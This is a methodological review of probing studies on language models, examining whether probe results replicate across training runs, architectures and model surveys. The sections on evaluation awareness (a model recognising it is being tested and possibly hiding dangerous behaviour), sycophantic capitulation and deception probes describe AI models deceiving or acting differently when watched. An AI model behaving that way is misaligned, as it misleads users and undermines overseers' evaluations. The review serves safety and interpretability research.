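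Comparisons between models of equal width make it less likely that a shortage of data explains the low scores. GPT-2 Medium has the same hidden size as Pythia-410M, and its probe scored 0.290 with the same number of tokens per dimension. Pythia-1B matches Pythia-1.4B on both measures, and its probe scored 0.246. These token budgets can therefore be enough at those widths. A model whose signal is harder to find could still need more tokens, and a learning curve for each low-scoring model would test this directly.

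### How the signal changed during training

Carmichael repeated the measurement on copies of the 1B and 1.4B models saved at ten points in training. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, fell to 20.6 for the 1B model and 18.4 for the 1.4B model.

| Training step | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 2,000 | 0.288 | 0.231 |
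| 4,000 | 0.226 | 0.254 |
| 8,000 | 0.242 | 0.156 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

The 1.4B architecture can support the signal, because its early checkpoints have it. Carmichael concludes that training first forms the signal there and then erases it. But the decline was not steady. At step 64,000, the 1.4B model was back at 0.214, a score that Carmichael would count as healthy. At step 16,000, the 1B model had fallen below the floor. Depending on when training stopped, the result would therefore have been two healthy models, two collapsed ones, or one of each.

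From step 8,000 onwards, each model's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.05 across checkpoints. The spread over probe starting weights at the end of training was only 0.012 for the 1B model and 0.006 for the 1.4B model, so the reported error bars leave out most of the variation within a training run. The 1B model still scored higher at all six of these checkpoints, which suggests that the difference between the two runs is not just chance variation at the final step.

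A falling score might also mean that the model has learned to use the information in its hidden states. If a model's probabilities accurately reflected everything in those states, its expected loss on each token would equal the entropy of its output, and no probe could predict the average loss better than the entropy does. The highest scores in the 1B run come from step 256, when perplexity was above 1,400 and the model could barely predict text. The hidden states could easily have contained useful information then that the output did not yet reflect.

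Carmichael also applied a control that removes whatever a small neural network can predict about the loss from the final layer. For the 1.4B model, the remaining signal was 0.113 at step 1,000 and 0.003 at the end, while the 1B model ended with 0.120. The extra information in the 1.4B model may have been lost or may have moved to the final layer, and this control doesn't show which. But better prediction can't be the whole explanation, since the larger Pythia models kept a signal.

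### Is the architecture responsible?

Carmichael's statistical test compares each possible pair of the eight Pythia sizes with the other six. Of the 28 pairs, the 410M and 1.4B models give the largest gap, so p = 1/28, or 0.036. Adding the model trained without duplicates gives p = 1/84, or 0.012.

These p-values are correct only if the researcher chose to test the combination of 24 layers and 16 heads before seeing the scores. If the researcher picks the two lowest-scoring models and then looks for what they share, that pair has the largest gap by definition. A better check is to calculate how often two models picked at random would have the same numbers of layers and heads. Two of the 28 pairs do, the 410M with the 1.4B and the 2.8B with the 6.9B, so the probability is 7%. The extra 1.4B run does make it less likely that the model's low score came from one unlucky training run.

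We also can't tell from the Pythia data which features of the architecture matter. The only sizes with 24 layers are also the only ones with 16 heads, so the effects of layers and heads can't be separated. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same hidden size, but they differ in number of layers, number of heads, head size and total parameters. Pythia's developers also changed the learning rate with model size.

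This architecture does not always produce a low score in other model families. GPT-2 Medium has the same 24 layers, 16 heads and 1,024-dimensional hidden states as Pythia-410M, but it scored 0.290 and Pythia-410M scored 0.105. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also have matching numbers of layers, heads and dimensions, but they scored 0.313 and 0.093. Carmichael accepts that the training recipe affects which architectures collapse. The paper's title is therefore too strong, because at most the architecture determines the outcome for a given training recipe.

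Comparisons between model families mix the effects of architecture and training, even when the models are the same size. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.263 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.091, and their ranges over seven probes did not overlap. This is good evidence that the two models differ on this measure, but they also differ in architecture, training text and training methods. Within the Llama family, the score fell from 0.286 at 1B to 0.091 at 3B, but architecture and training again both changed.

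The practical differences were smaller than the differences in scores. Carmichael flagged the 10% of tokens with the highest probe scores and, separately, the 10% with the lowest confidence. A token counted as an error if its loss was above the median. The probe alone caught 11.4% of the errors in Mistral 7B, 9.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.4% in Llama 3.2 3B. For GPT-2 it caught 10.8%, compared with 8.1% for a random ranking. When each method flagged 20% of tokens, the random ranking caught 13.0%, and the probes on all six models caught 11.6% to 14.9%.

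### Why more test questions cannot replace more models

If the claim is about an architecture, the unit of replication is a trained model. The starting weights and the order of the training text are random, so training the same architecture again gives a somewhat different model. Suppose probe scores vary between such runs with a standard deviation τ, and testing each model on a limited set of questions adds a standard error s. With k runs of each architecture, each tested on its own sample of questions, the difference between the two average scores has variance

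2(τ² + s²) / k

More questions reduce s but leave τ unchanged, so with one run of each architecture, the standard deviation of the difference can't fall below √2·τ. The researcher also can't estimate τ from a single run of each, and so can't tell how large this limit is.

Suppose two architectures have the same average AUROC, τ is 0.03, and s is 0.02 with 1,000 questions. A researcher trains each architecture once and tests the difference at the 5% level, counting only the error from the questions.

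| Questions per model | Standard error from questions alone | Actual standard deviation of the difference | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.051 | 28% |
| 4,000 | 0.014 | 0.045 | 54% |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 90% |

Adding test questions makes the false conclusion about architecture more likely. The two models in the experiment do differ, and a larger test set detects the difference more reliably, but it is a mistake to attribute that difference to the architecture. Someone choosing which of the two models to monitor can use the result as it is.

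In Carmichael's comparison of 17 models from six families, the p-value depends heavily on the unit of analysis. Each model had seven probes, giving 119 scores. Treating these scores as independent gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the differences between families, while a permutation test on the 17 model averages gives 0.053. Carmichael warns that the smaller p-value is unreliable because probes on the same model share their data.

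### Training the same architecture again

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders to separate the properties of one trained model from those of the training procedure. In one experiment, they trained a small network on BERT's frozen hidden states to work out whom a pronoun refers to, a set-up much like a probe. Accuracy was similar across runs, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points, but the correlation between the network's gender bias and the real gender balance of occupations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Differences in training the small network explained only part of the range. A researcher who compared one run of each of two model designs could therefore have found a large difference in bias even if the designs were equivalent.

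"The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis" introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both the trained models and the test items. The paper used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias by swapping pronouns in BERT's training text. One continued training the 25 existing models, and the other trained 25 new ones from scratch. The bias correlation was 0.064 lower with the new models (p = 0.132). Resampling only the models would have given p = 0.005, and resampling only the test items p = 0.053. With only 60 occupations to test, 25 runs per method were not enough to establish a difference.

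Pairing helped when both conditions could start from the same model. Continuing to train the 25 original models on swapped text lowered the bias correlation by 0.162 (p = 0.001), with each model serving as its own comparison. Two different architectures can't share starting weights, so comparing them requires averaging out the differences between runs.

The Multi-Bootstrap also needs more than a few runs. With only one, every resample contains the same run, so the estimated variation between runs is zero. The method understates the standard error from this variation by about 29% on average with two runs and about 11% with five.

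In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied models closer to current ones. They trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters, giving ten runs per size. They then probed the models for seven properties of text, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. The scores were similar across runs and mostly rose with model size. One run may often be representative for targets like these, whose labels come from the text.

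Two of the ten 410M runs became unstable during training and performed unusually badly, although the researchers used the same settings for all ten. Someone who had only one of those two runs would probably have attributed its poor performance to the architecture.

Labels based on the model's behaviour are less stable. On two multiple-choice tests, van der Wal and colleagues measured how often different training runs of the same model size chose the same answers. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5 at the end of training, even though the runs had similar accuracy. A probe that predicts whether the model answers correctly would therefore have different labels in each run.

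Accuracy can vary between runs too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy on many benchmarks between 1.3B-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. These differences appeared even when the data order was the same and only the starting weights changed. The selection effects that make two models hard to compare can therefore also arise between two runs of one architecture.

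The layer where a model performs a task may also differ between runs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how different runs of Pythia-14M work out the meaning of ambiguous words. The runs' performance developed in much the same way, but their most important attention heads were in different layers. A replication that examined only the layer identified in the original model could miss these heads.

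Some differences between architectures exist before any training, so Méloux and colleagues compare a trained model with 100 copies of the same architecture that have random weights. Subtracting the random copies' average score makes comparisons between architectures fairer. This takes little compute because the copies need no training, but it does not measure how much trained models vary.

Most developers release only one run of each model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds that the released models reflect commercial and research interests, so they are not a representative sample of possible models. Testing more of them helps, but models from one developer often share training text and methods, so ten of these provide less evidence about architecture than ten independent models.

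Running the same probe on all ten PolyPythias versions of the 70M, 160M and 410M models would directly test part of Carmichael's claim. If the stable 410M runs all scored near 0.10 and the smaller models stayed above 0.30, chance variation in training could not explain the gap between those sizes. The test would not separate the effects of depth, heads and width. It also could not repeat the comparison of the 1B and 1.4B models, because PolyPythias has no runs larger than 410M.

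## Surveys that run one probe on many models

Few researchers can train the same architecture several times, so most evidence on whether a probing result generalises comes from surveys of released models. A survey runs the same probing procedure on every model and looks for a pattern in the scores, such as a rise with model size.

### Counting successes in 25 models

Li and Kim probed models for grammaticality, where the labels are the same for every model. They fitted their probes on sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then evaluated them on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 datasets that each test one grammatical contrast with 2,000 sentences. The probes succeeded on 9 datasets (13.4%) for Pythia-14M and 63 (94.0%) for Qwen3-14B. Pythia-14M was an outlier, since the probes succeeded on at least 27 datasets for every other model.

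These counts depend on the criterion for success, which requires both a significant improvement over shuffled labels and a margin of at least five percentage points. For each model and dataset, Li and Kim tested significance by comparing the average accuracy of 100 probes, each fitted on a different random sample of sentences, with that of the shuffled-label probes.

The significance requirement probably had little effect. If accuracy varied between probes with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two averages of 100 probes would have a standard error of 0.7 points. A margin of about 2.5 points would then be significant, even after correcting for 67 tests. Fitting 1,000 probes would lower that margin to under one point, even with no additional sentences. Most of the borderline cases therefore depended on the five-point minimum. Li and Kim based this minimum on probes fitted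 at the word just before a sentence became ungrammatical, where there is nothing to detect. Those results ranged from −2.6 to 1.7 points.

Counting successes also distorts the differences between models. Suppose the margin over shuffled labels varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 10 points. A model with an average margin of 5 points would succeed on 50% of the datasets, one with 15 points on 84%, and one with 25 points on 98%. The first ten-point improvement adds 34 percentage points to the success rate and the next adds only 14. But the counting rule did not create the trend with model size, because average accuracy also rose with model size.

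Small samples do not explain Pythia-14M's result either, because an accuracy near 50% on 2,000 test sentences has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Li and Kim also checked whether the probes were detecting how probable a sentence was instead of whether it was grammatical. When they fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

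All 25 models, including Pythia-14M, gave the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability more often than chance, so a low success rate does not mean that a model is insensitive to grammar. Li and Kim probed only the final layer, and another layer might have given a different ranking. The ranking also changed with the training data. When they fitted each probe on a single BLiMP dataset and tested it across 40 BLiMP datasets, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest success rate instead of Qwen3-14B.

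### A claimed scaling law for evaluation awareness

Safety researchers worry that a model could hide dangerous behaviour if it recognised that it was being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for this ability in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for deployment prompts from the average for test prompts, then used the resulting direction to classify 400 prompts from another dataset. The labels describe the prompts, so they are the same for every model. The scores tended to rise with model size, and Chaudhary and colleagues concluded that they follow a power law, growing in proportion to a fixed power of the number of parameters.

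The evidence for a law is weak, partly because of how awareness is scored. The score is the absolute difference between the best layer's AUROC and 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.30 counts as much as one of 0.70. But an AUROC of 0.30 would mean that the direction learned from one dataset ranked the other dataset backwards, which would be evidence against a general representation of being tested.

Choosing the best layer on the same 400 prompts also favours larger models, which usually have more layers. If half the prompts were tests, useless probes would produce a best score of about 0.06 with 20 independent layers and 0.08 with 80, though the bias is smaller in real models because their layers are not independent. The score cannot exceed 0.5, so a power law must eventually fail, which limits its use for forecasting.

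The choice of models matters even more. Chaudhary and colleagues removed the Qwen models from the main analysis because the small ones had unusually high scores and the scores did not rise with size. They suspected that Qwen's developers had trained on evaluation data. They may be right, but removing a family that does not fit the trend makes the trend look more general than it is. Gemma-3-27B, which they kept, did not fit the trend either. GPT-OSS-20B's score varied substantially between three chat templates, the formats that mark where each message begins and ends. The survey is evidence that larger models in four families tend to score higher, with some clear exceptions.

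### High scores from easy and hard questions

Correctness probes have different labels for each model. Kazei trained them on three models that answered nearly the same share of 784 questions correctly. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training cutoff. Kazei compared each probe with a difficulty baseline, a classifier given the question's category, subject area, and simple features of its wording.

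| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 30.0% | 31.9% | 30.6% |
| Correct before the cutoff | 47.3% | 69.6% | 80.7% |
| Correct after the cutoff | 19.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Probe accuracy | 82.4% | 89.7% | 94.3% |
| Difficulty baseline | 80.0% | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| Margin over the baseline (points) | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The probe's accuracy was 12 points higher on Llama than on Qwen, but its margin over the baseline was the same. The cutoff explains much of the difference. A rule that predicts a model will be right on every question about events before the cutoff and wrong on every later one would be correct for 92.6% of Llama's answers and 82.9% of Gemma's. For Qwen, the rule would do slightly worse than always predicting "wrong", which is correct 70.0% of the time. The three models had almost the same overall accuracy, but they failed on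 different mixes of questions.

The equal margins do not show that the internal signals are equally strong, because Llama's baseline left only 8.2 points for the probe to gain, compared with 20 for Qwen. Kazei also tested balanced samples, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, from PopQA and TriviaQA. The Llama probe beat the best text-based classifier by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, while the Qwen probe beat it by 4.4 and 9.6. On balanced samples of the original questions, Llama had the smallest margin of the three models, at 0.9 points. Shuffled labels produced an average margin of 0.6, so Llama's 0.9 is not evidence of a signal. A survey that used only the original questions would have missed Llama's large advantage on PopQA and TriviaQA.

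Kazei also used only questions from before the cutoff, which removes the cutoff cue, but Llama got only 57 of these wrong. The average margin was 11.4 points in balanced samples. However, when Kazei resampled the questions themselves, with a simpler baseline and a fixed layer, the 95% interval ran from −2.0 to 8.5 points.

Llama's advantage on PopQA and TriviaQA is better supported. Refusals count as incorrect answers, and Llama refused often, so its probe might simply have predicted refusals. When Kazei removed the refusals, the margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. Averaged over six transfers to question sets they had not been trained on, Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label, while the Qwen and Gemma probes did worse than that guess. A probe that had learned only which topics were difficult in one question set would probably not have transferred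 so well.

### Predicting one model's errors from another model

If a probe mainly detects difficult questions, one trained on another model's hidden states should work too. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, before the model answered. They trained one probe to predict a model's correctness from its own hidden states, and others to predict it from the hidden states of different models reading the same question.

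Probes on other models' hidden states did about as well as probes on a model's own. In a version of the experiment that also included the larger Qwen-3-32B, Ashuach and colleagues compared each model's own probe with the best probe on another model. On the factual questions, the difference in AUROC for the three smaller models ranged from −0.012 to +0.021. On mathematics problems, a model's own hidden states gave no advantage.

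This is possible because models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose models A and B are each right on 60% of questions, and are both right or both wrong on 80%. Then both are right on 50%, both are wrong on 30%, and each alone is right on 10%. B is right on 83% of the questions that A gets right and on 25% of those that A gets wrong. Whether B was right would therefore predict A's correctness with an AUROC of 0.79, without any information from inside A.

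Much of the shared difficulty comes from what a question is about. Ashuach and colleagues kept only the names and nouns from each question, put them into a simple sentence, and trained probes on the model's hidden states for that sentence. The probes retained 54% to 75% of the above-chance performance on factual questions and 76% on the MATH dataset. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they fell to chance, presumably because difficulty there depends on the calculation.

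Correctness probing results can appear to replicate across models even when the probes detect nothing specific to each model. If a survey mixes easy and hard questions, the probes may succeed on every model by detecting which questions are hard for all of them. A more capable model may also represent difficulty better, which would raise its probe's score even if the model had no better information about its own answers. For example, Gemma's hidden states were usually the best for predicting the other two models' correctness on factual questions.

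To look for information specific to one model, Ashuach and colleagues evaluated the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other incorrectly. On the factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an AUROC advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers, and 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth. On MATH, there was still no advantage when averaged over layers. The GSM1K results are less precise because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

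Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions alone don't explain the advantage, because they would hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the probes on other models got much worse. But the selection itself explains part of that fall. When the models disagree, A is wrong exactly when B is right, so any signal in B's hidden states about B's own success predicts A's failure. The advantage is still evidence that the hidden states contain information specific to each model, because this reversal could not happen without it. It does not measure how much a model's own hidden states help on ordinary questions, and on the full test sets they helped very little.

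### AUROC with different numbers of errors

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) probed for errors in tool calls, the structured commands a model writes to operate other software. They tested 18 models on 750 calls each and left out four that got about a fifth or more of their calls wrong. They prefer AUROC for comparing models because it is "invariant to class imbalance".

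That is true of its expected value but not of its precision, which depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. Yeats and colleagues tested each probe on 30% of the calls, which included about 20 errors for the most accurate model and 37 for the least accurate models they kept. If the true AUROC were 0.85, the standard errors would be about 0.055 and 0.041. Probes on 70B models scored about 0.06 higher on average than probes on models of about 8B parameters. That difference is roughly twice its standard error if the four large and nine small models are independent.

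Even the expected AUROC is comparable across models only if they make similar errors. A more accurate model tends to answer easy questions correctly, so its AUROC can differ for reasons unrelated to class balance.

Question difficulty probably affects this survey too. The models made far more errors with Java and JavaScript tools than with Python ones. The most accurate model, watt-tool-70B, made 48 of its 66 errors on Java and JavaScript calls, which were a fifth of all calls. Based on the published accuracies, the programming language alone would predict errors with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.79 for the 14 models in the main analysis, while most of the probes scored above 0.80. A hidden state at the end of a tool call almost certainly contains the programming language, so a probe could reach much of its score that way. The language would predict errors slightly better for the 70B models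 (0.74 on average) than for the 8B ones (0.72), which could explain only part of the gap between them.

Yeats and colleagues also tested whether model accuracy could explain the probes' performance. The two were almost unrelated among the nine 8B models, with an R² of 0.005. But nine models are too few to rule out a relationship, since the 95% interval for the correlation extends to about 0.6 in either direction. The narrow range of accuracies, from 83.6% to 88.8%, and sampling error in the AUROCs would also make any relationship harder to detect.

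Small test sets can also produce apparent differences between the models in a survey. *Intention Collapse* covers three models and three benchmarks, with 200 questions for each combination, only 40 of them in the test set. The paper reports an AUROC above chance in some combinations but not others. We should expect such mixed results even if the signal is equally strong in all nine combinations. With 14 correct answers and 26 errors, a split that matches the average accuracy without step-by-step reasoning, the null standard deviation of the AUROC is 0.097. If the true AUROC were 0.70 in every combination, only about five of the nine would have intervals that excluded 0.5.

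The problem is worse for the most accurate models. In *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probability a model gave its chosen answer could distinguish correct answers from errors. They used output probabilities instead of probes on hidden states, but AUROC is calculated the same way. GPT-6 Sol made one error on 172 examination questions. Its AUROC would be the share of the 171 correct answers that had a higher probability than the wrong one, so a useless confidence score could give any value from 0 to 1. The error was on a question about preventing hip fractures, in an examination held more than a decade ago, and Madrid-García and colleagues suspect that the official answer is out of date. GPT-6 Luna made four errors, so its AUROC would have to exceed 0.74 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

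At GPT-6 Sol's accuracy, a researcher would need about 3,400 similar questions to collect 20 errors. Fewer are needed if the questions are harder. On 52 difficult diagnostic cases, GPT-6 Sol made 12 errors and had an AUROC of 0.872. Jev 1.13, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers without generating text, made 26 errors and had an AUROC of 0.737. But each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.07. If the estimates are independent, the difference between them is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so even these cases are too few to rank the two models.

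### Separating size from everything that comes with it

A survey can estimate how often a probe works on models like the ones it includes. Explaining why the scores differ is much harder, because larger models are usually more accurate, and models from different families also differ in training text, architecture and fine-tuning.

Regression can separate the effects of size and accuracy only if the two vary somewhat independently. If their correlation across models is r, including both in a regression multiplies the variance of the estimated size effect by 1/(1 − r²), other things being equal. With r = 0.9, the factor is 5.3, so a survey of 14 models would estimate the effect of size about as precisely as a survey of three models in which size and accuracy were uncorrelated. Testing each model on more questions does not change this factor.

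All four 70B models in the tool-calling survey are versions of Llama 3, so they provide little independent evidence about size. Their higher scores could come from size or from something specific to the large Llama models. Adding more fine-tuned versions would not help distinguish these explanations.

Comparing models that share a starting point removes some of the confounding. Yeats and colleagues compared two models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. Probes had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 on the general-purpose version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes-3, a version fine-tuned for tool use. Architecture and initial training can't explain the gap, because the two models share both.

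But the fine-tuning also changed how often the models failed and what kinds of errors they made. The general-purpose version got 53% of the calls right, which left 352 errors for training and testing its probe, while Hermes-3 got 84% right, which left 123. Of the general-purpose version's errors, 79% involved an argument of the wrong data type, compared with 31% for Hermes-3. The general-purpose version's probe may have scored higher because it had more errors to learn from, or because most of them were of one easily recognised kind. Fine-tuning for tool use could therefore have lowered the probe's score without weakening the model's internal representation of any particular kind of error.

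## Replication attempts: giving way under pressure, and deception

While surveys show how widely a probe works, replication attempts retest a particular finding. Researchers have recently retested whether a model's hidden states reveal that it is about to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and whether they reveal deception. In both attempts, scores changed sharply between models or datasets, for reasons that usually had little to do with architecture.

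### A null result in two small models

Aamir and Bin Adil first looked for signs of giving way in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B in September 2026. They used 300 trivia questions and four styles of objection, each worded as one fixed sentence. For each matched question, they took the average hidden state of the exchanges in which the model gave way and subtracted the average of those in which it held firm. They used the mean of these differences as their probe direction.

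At the best layer, the AUROC was 0.582 for Qwen (48 matched questions) and 0.548 for Llama (40). With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.504 for Qwen (standard deviation 0.035) and 0.487 for Llama (0.047), which put the significance thresholds at 0.574 and 0.581. Qwen passed narrowly and Llama failed, but Aamir and Bin Adil call the result null in both models because neither came near the 0.70 they required of a usable direction.

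The data support that narrower claim. If the shuffled standard deviations approximate the sampling error, 0.70 is more than three standard errors above either estimate. The data are less informative about weak signals, because with a true AUROC of 0.60, Llama would have passed its threshold only about two-thirds of the time.

Qwen's narrow pass is also doubtful. The shuffled scores averaged about 0.5. Choosing the best layer again for each shuffle would have raised that average, so the shuffles probably did not repeat this step. Qwen scored 2.2 standard deviations above its shuffled average. If its 28 layers behaved like ten independent ones, at least one would score that high by chance about 12% of the time.

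### From 568 questions to 17

In November, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked whether a usable direction appears in larger models (*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*). They registered their predictions before collecting data, tested eight models on 568 questions, and wrote five versions of each style of objection.

The sample shrank at each step. For Qwen2.5-7B, 381 first answers passed an automatic text match for correctness, and 345 of those also passed a check by a judge model. Aamir and Bin Adil set aside about half the questions for intervention tests. Each remaining question had four exchanges, one for each style, and only 75 questions produced both outcomes. Across the eight models, the number of matched questions ranged from 17 to 84.

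| Model | Exchanges in which it gave way | Matched questions | AUROC | Permutation threshold | Rough 95% interval for the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.9% | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | 0.50–0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.0% | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | 0.55–0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.7% | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3% | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | 0.71–0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | 0.60–0.84 |
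| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.6% | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | 0.51–0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | 0.61–0.81 |

Aamir and Bin Adil give no intervals for these AUROCs. The last column is an approximation that treats the distance from 0.5 to the threshold as two standard errors. It is noisy because the threshold is based on 20 shuffles, and it ignores the upward bias from picking the best layer.

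The interval for Qwen2.5-0.5B includes both chance and the 7B model's score. If the 0.5B model had a true AUROC of 0.632, the same as the 1.5B model's estimate, it would pass its threshold only about 28% of the time. Even with a true AUROC of 0.70, it would pass little more than half the time. The 0.5B model is therefore untested, and Aamir and Bin Adil describe it as underpowered. Elsewhere they argue that every failure is a measured absence, because the same procedure perfectly detected whether the user had objected in all eight models. But an experiment with 17 questions can detect a signal that strong and still miss a weaker one.

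The best-supported difference is between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose AUROCs differ by 0.161, about three times the standard error of the difference. The two models had similar numbers of matched questions, so a smaller sample does not explain the 3B model's lower score.

### The drop from 7B to 14B

The AUROC then fell from 0.778 at 7B to 0.720 at 14B, and Aamir and Bin Adil suggest two possible explanations. The signal may have plateaued, so that models larger than 7B don't represent giving way any more clearly. Or the probe may have had too little data, because the 14B model was the hardest to sway and gave way in only 123 exchanges.

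The shortage of data was probably smaller than it looks from the figure of 123, which appears to cover only the half of the questions used for the probe. At a rate of 18.3%, the 7B model's 345 questions would produce about 250 such exchanges, or about 125 in one half. The number of matched questions still fell by 19%. For a probe based on the difference between two averages, class separation grows at most with the square root of the sample size. Under the usual normal approximation, 19% fewer questions would lower an AUROC of 0.778 to about 0.755 at worst.

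Sampling error could easily account for the rest. The standard error of the difference between the two models is about 0.07, more than the whole drop of 0.058. The signal at 14B could be weaker than at 7B, equally strong or stronger. Refitting the 7B probe on random sets of 61 matched questions would measure the effect of the smaller sample, but finding out which of these is true requires more questions for the 14B model.

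### The 0.70 gate and the intervention tests

Aamir and Bin Adil also argue that their 0.70 gate identifies directions that affect behaviour. Removing the probe's direction made Qwen2.5-7B give way less often, but had no significant effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which had barely passed the gate, or on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had failed it.

Three models are too few to establish this pattern. If only one of three responds, it will be the one with the highest AUROC a third of the time by chance. The estimates also do not follow the order of the AUROCs, since giving way fell by 2.1 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and rose by 1.4 in Llama. The AUROCs of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differ by only about one standard error, so Llama's direction may not be weaker. Qwen2.5-14B would have been a useful fourth case. Aamir and Bin Adil predict no effect in that model, but they postponed the test because of a spending limit.

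The difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B is better supported than this explanation of it. Llama's interval allows a fall of at most 2.0 points, which rules out both the 4.8-point fall in Qwen and the 5.7-point fall expected if the removal had the same proportional effect in Llama. Low power therefore does not explain why the effect did not appear in Llama.

A software problem complicates the Llama result. The program that Aamir and Bin Adil used for interventions made Llama fall into repetitive loops in 13% of exchanges, versus under 1% in their ordinary runs. The loops were equally common with and without the removal, so they could not have created a false difference, but they could have made a real one look smaller. If the removal did nothing in those exchanges, a 4.8-point reduction would shrink to about 4.2, which the interval still excludes, although the model was not behaving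 normally during the test.

The three Llama models are also not independent. Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and training the pruned models to imitate larger Llama models. The rise in AUROC across the three models (0.569, 0.655 and 0.710) may partly reflect how much each smaller model inherited from the 8B model. Qwen's developers trained each size separately, so the evidence for an effect of size comes mainly from the Qwen series.

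### Detecting the objection instead of the outcome

The probe could also have learned which style of objection the user made. Each question appeared once with each style, so all 1,499 matched pairs (two exchanges on the same question with different outcomes) differed in style as well. Style predicts the outcome because some objections work better than others.

In Qwen2.5-7B, plain doubt and an emotional appeal had different effects on 64 questions, and only plain doubt worked on 49 of them. A rule that used only the style would therefore rank 77% of those pairs correctly. The same calculation gives 77% for Qwen2.5-14B and 70% for Llama-3.1-8B, where emotional appeals worked better, but only 56% for Qwen2.5-3B and 54% for Llama-3.2-1B. Without the 0.5B model, which was not tested, these percentages have a rank correlation of 0.86 with the probes' AUROCs. The apparent effect of model size could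 therefore come partly from differences in how strongly style affects each model. The calculation covers only two of the four styles, so it cannot show how much of any probe's score came from style.

Aamir and Bin Adil found direct evidence of the problem in the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B, 57.1% of the heads exceeded their individual thresholds, compared with 25.0% in the middle third of the network. Very little processing of the text has happened by the first layer, so its heads must have been responding to the wording.

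To check the main direction, they fitted a direction within each style and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. All 46 similarities were positive. But the same questions appear in every style, so these directions could be similar because they all pick out questions on which the model is unsure. Their similarity to the main direction ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. This is better evidence, because the main direction comes from comparing outcomes within a question. Still, some of this similarity is expected because the directions were fitted to many of the same exchanges.

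Wording certainly explains another failed replication. In the September study, emotional appeals seemed far more effective than plain doubt on Llama-3.2-1B. On 32 questions only the emotional appeal worked, and on 8 only plain doubt did. With five wordings of each style, those counts were 30 and 35, respectively. The model was the same, so the first result depended on the particular sentences used.

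### The attention-head finding

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, reported a much stronger signal. A linear probe on Gemma-3-4B's hidden states was 99.6% accurate at distinguishing dialogues in which the model gave way from those in which it held firm. They then shifted the model's activations along the probe directions. Shifting a small set of attention heads lowered the rate of giving way from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Shifting the hidden states instead gave rates of 41.2% in Gemma and 44.2% in Llama. In Llama, this was no better than shifting them along random directions.

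The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 164 questions, roughly half of which the models first answered correctly. At that size, if the two runs are treated as independent, the reduction is less than one standard error in Gemma and nearly four in Llama.

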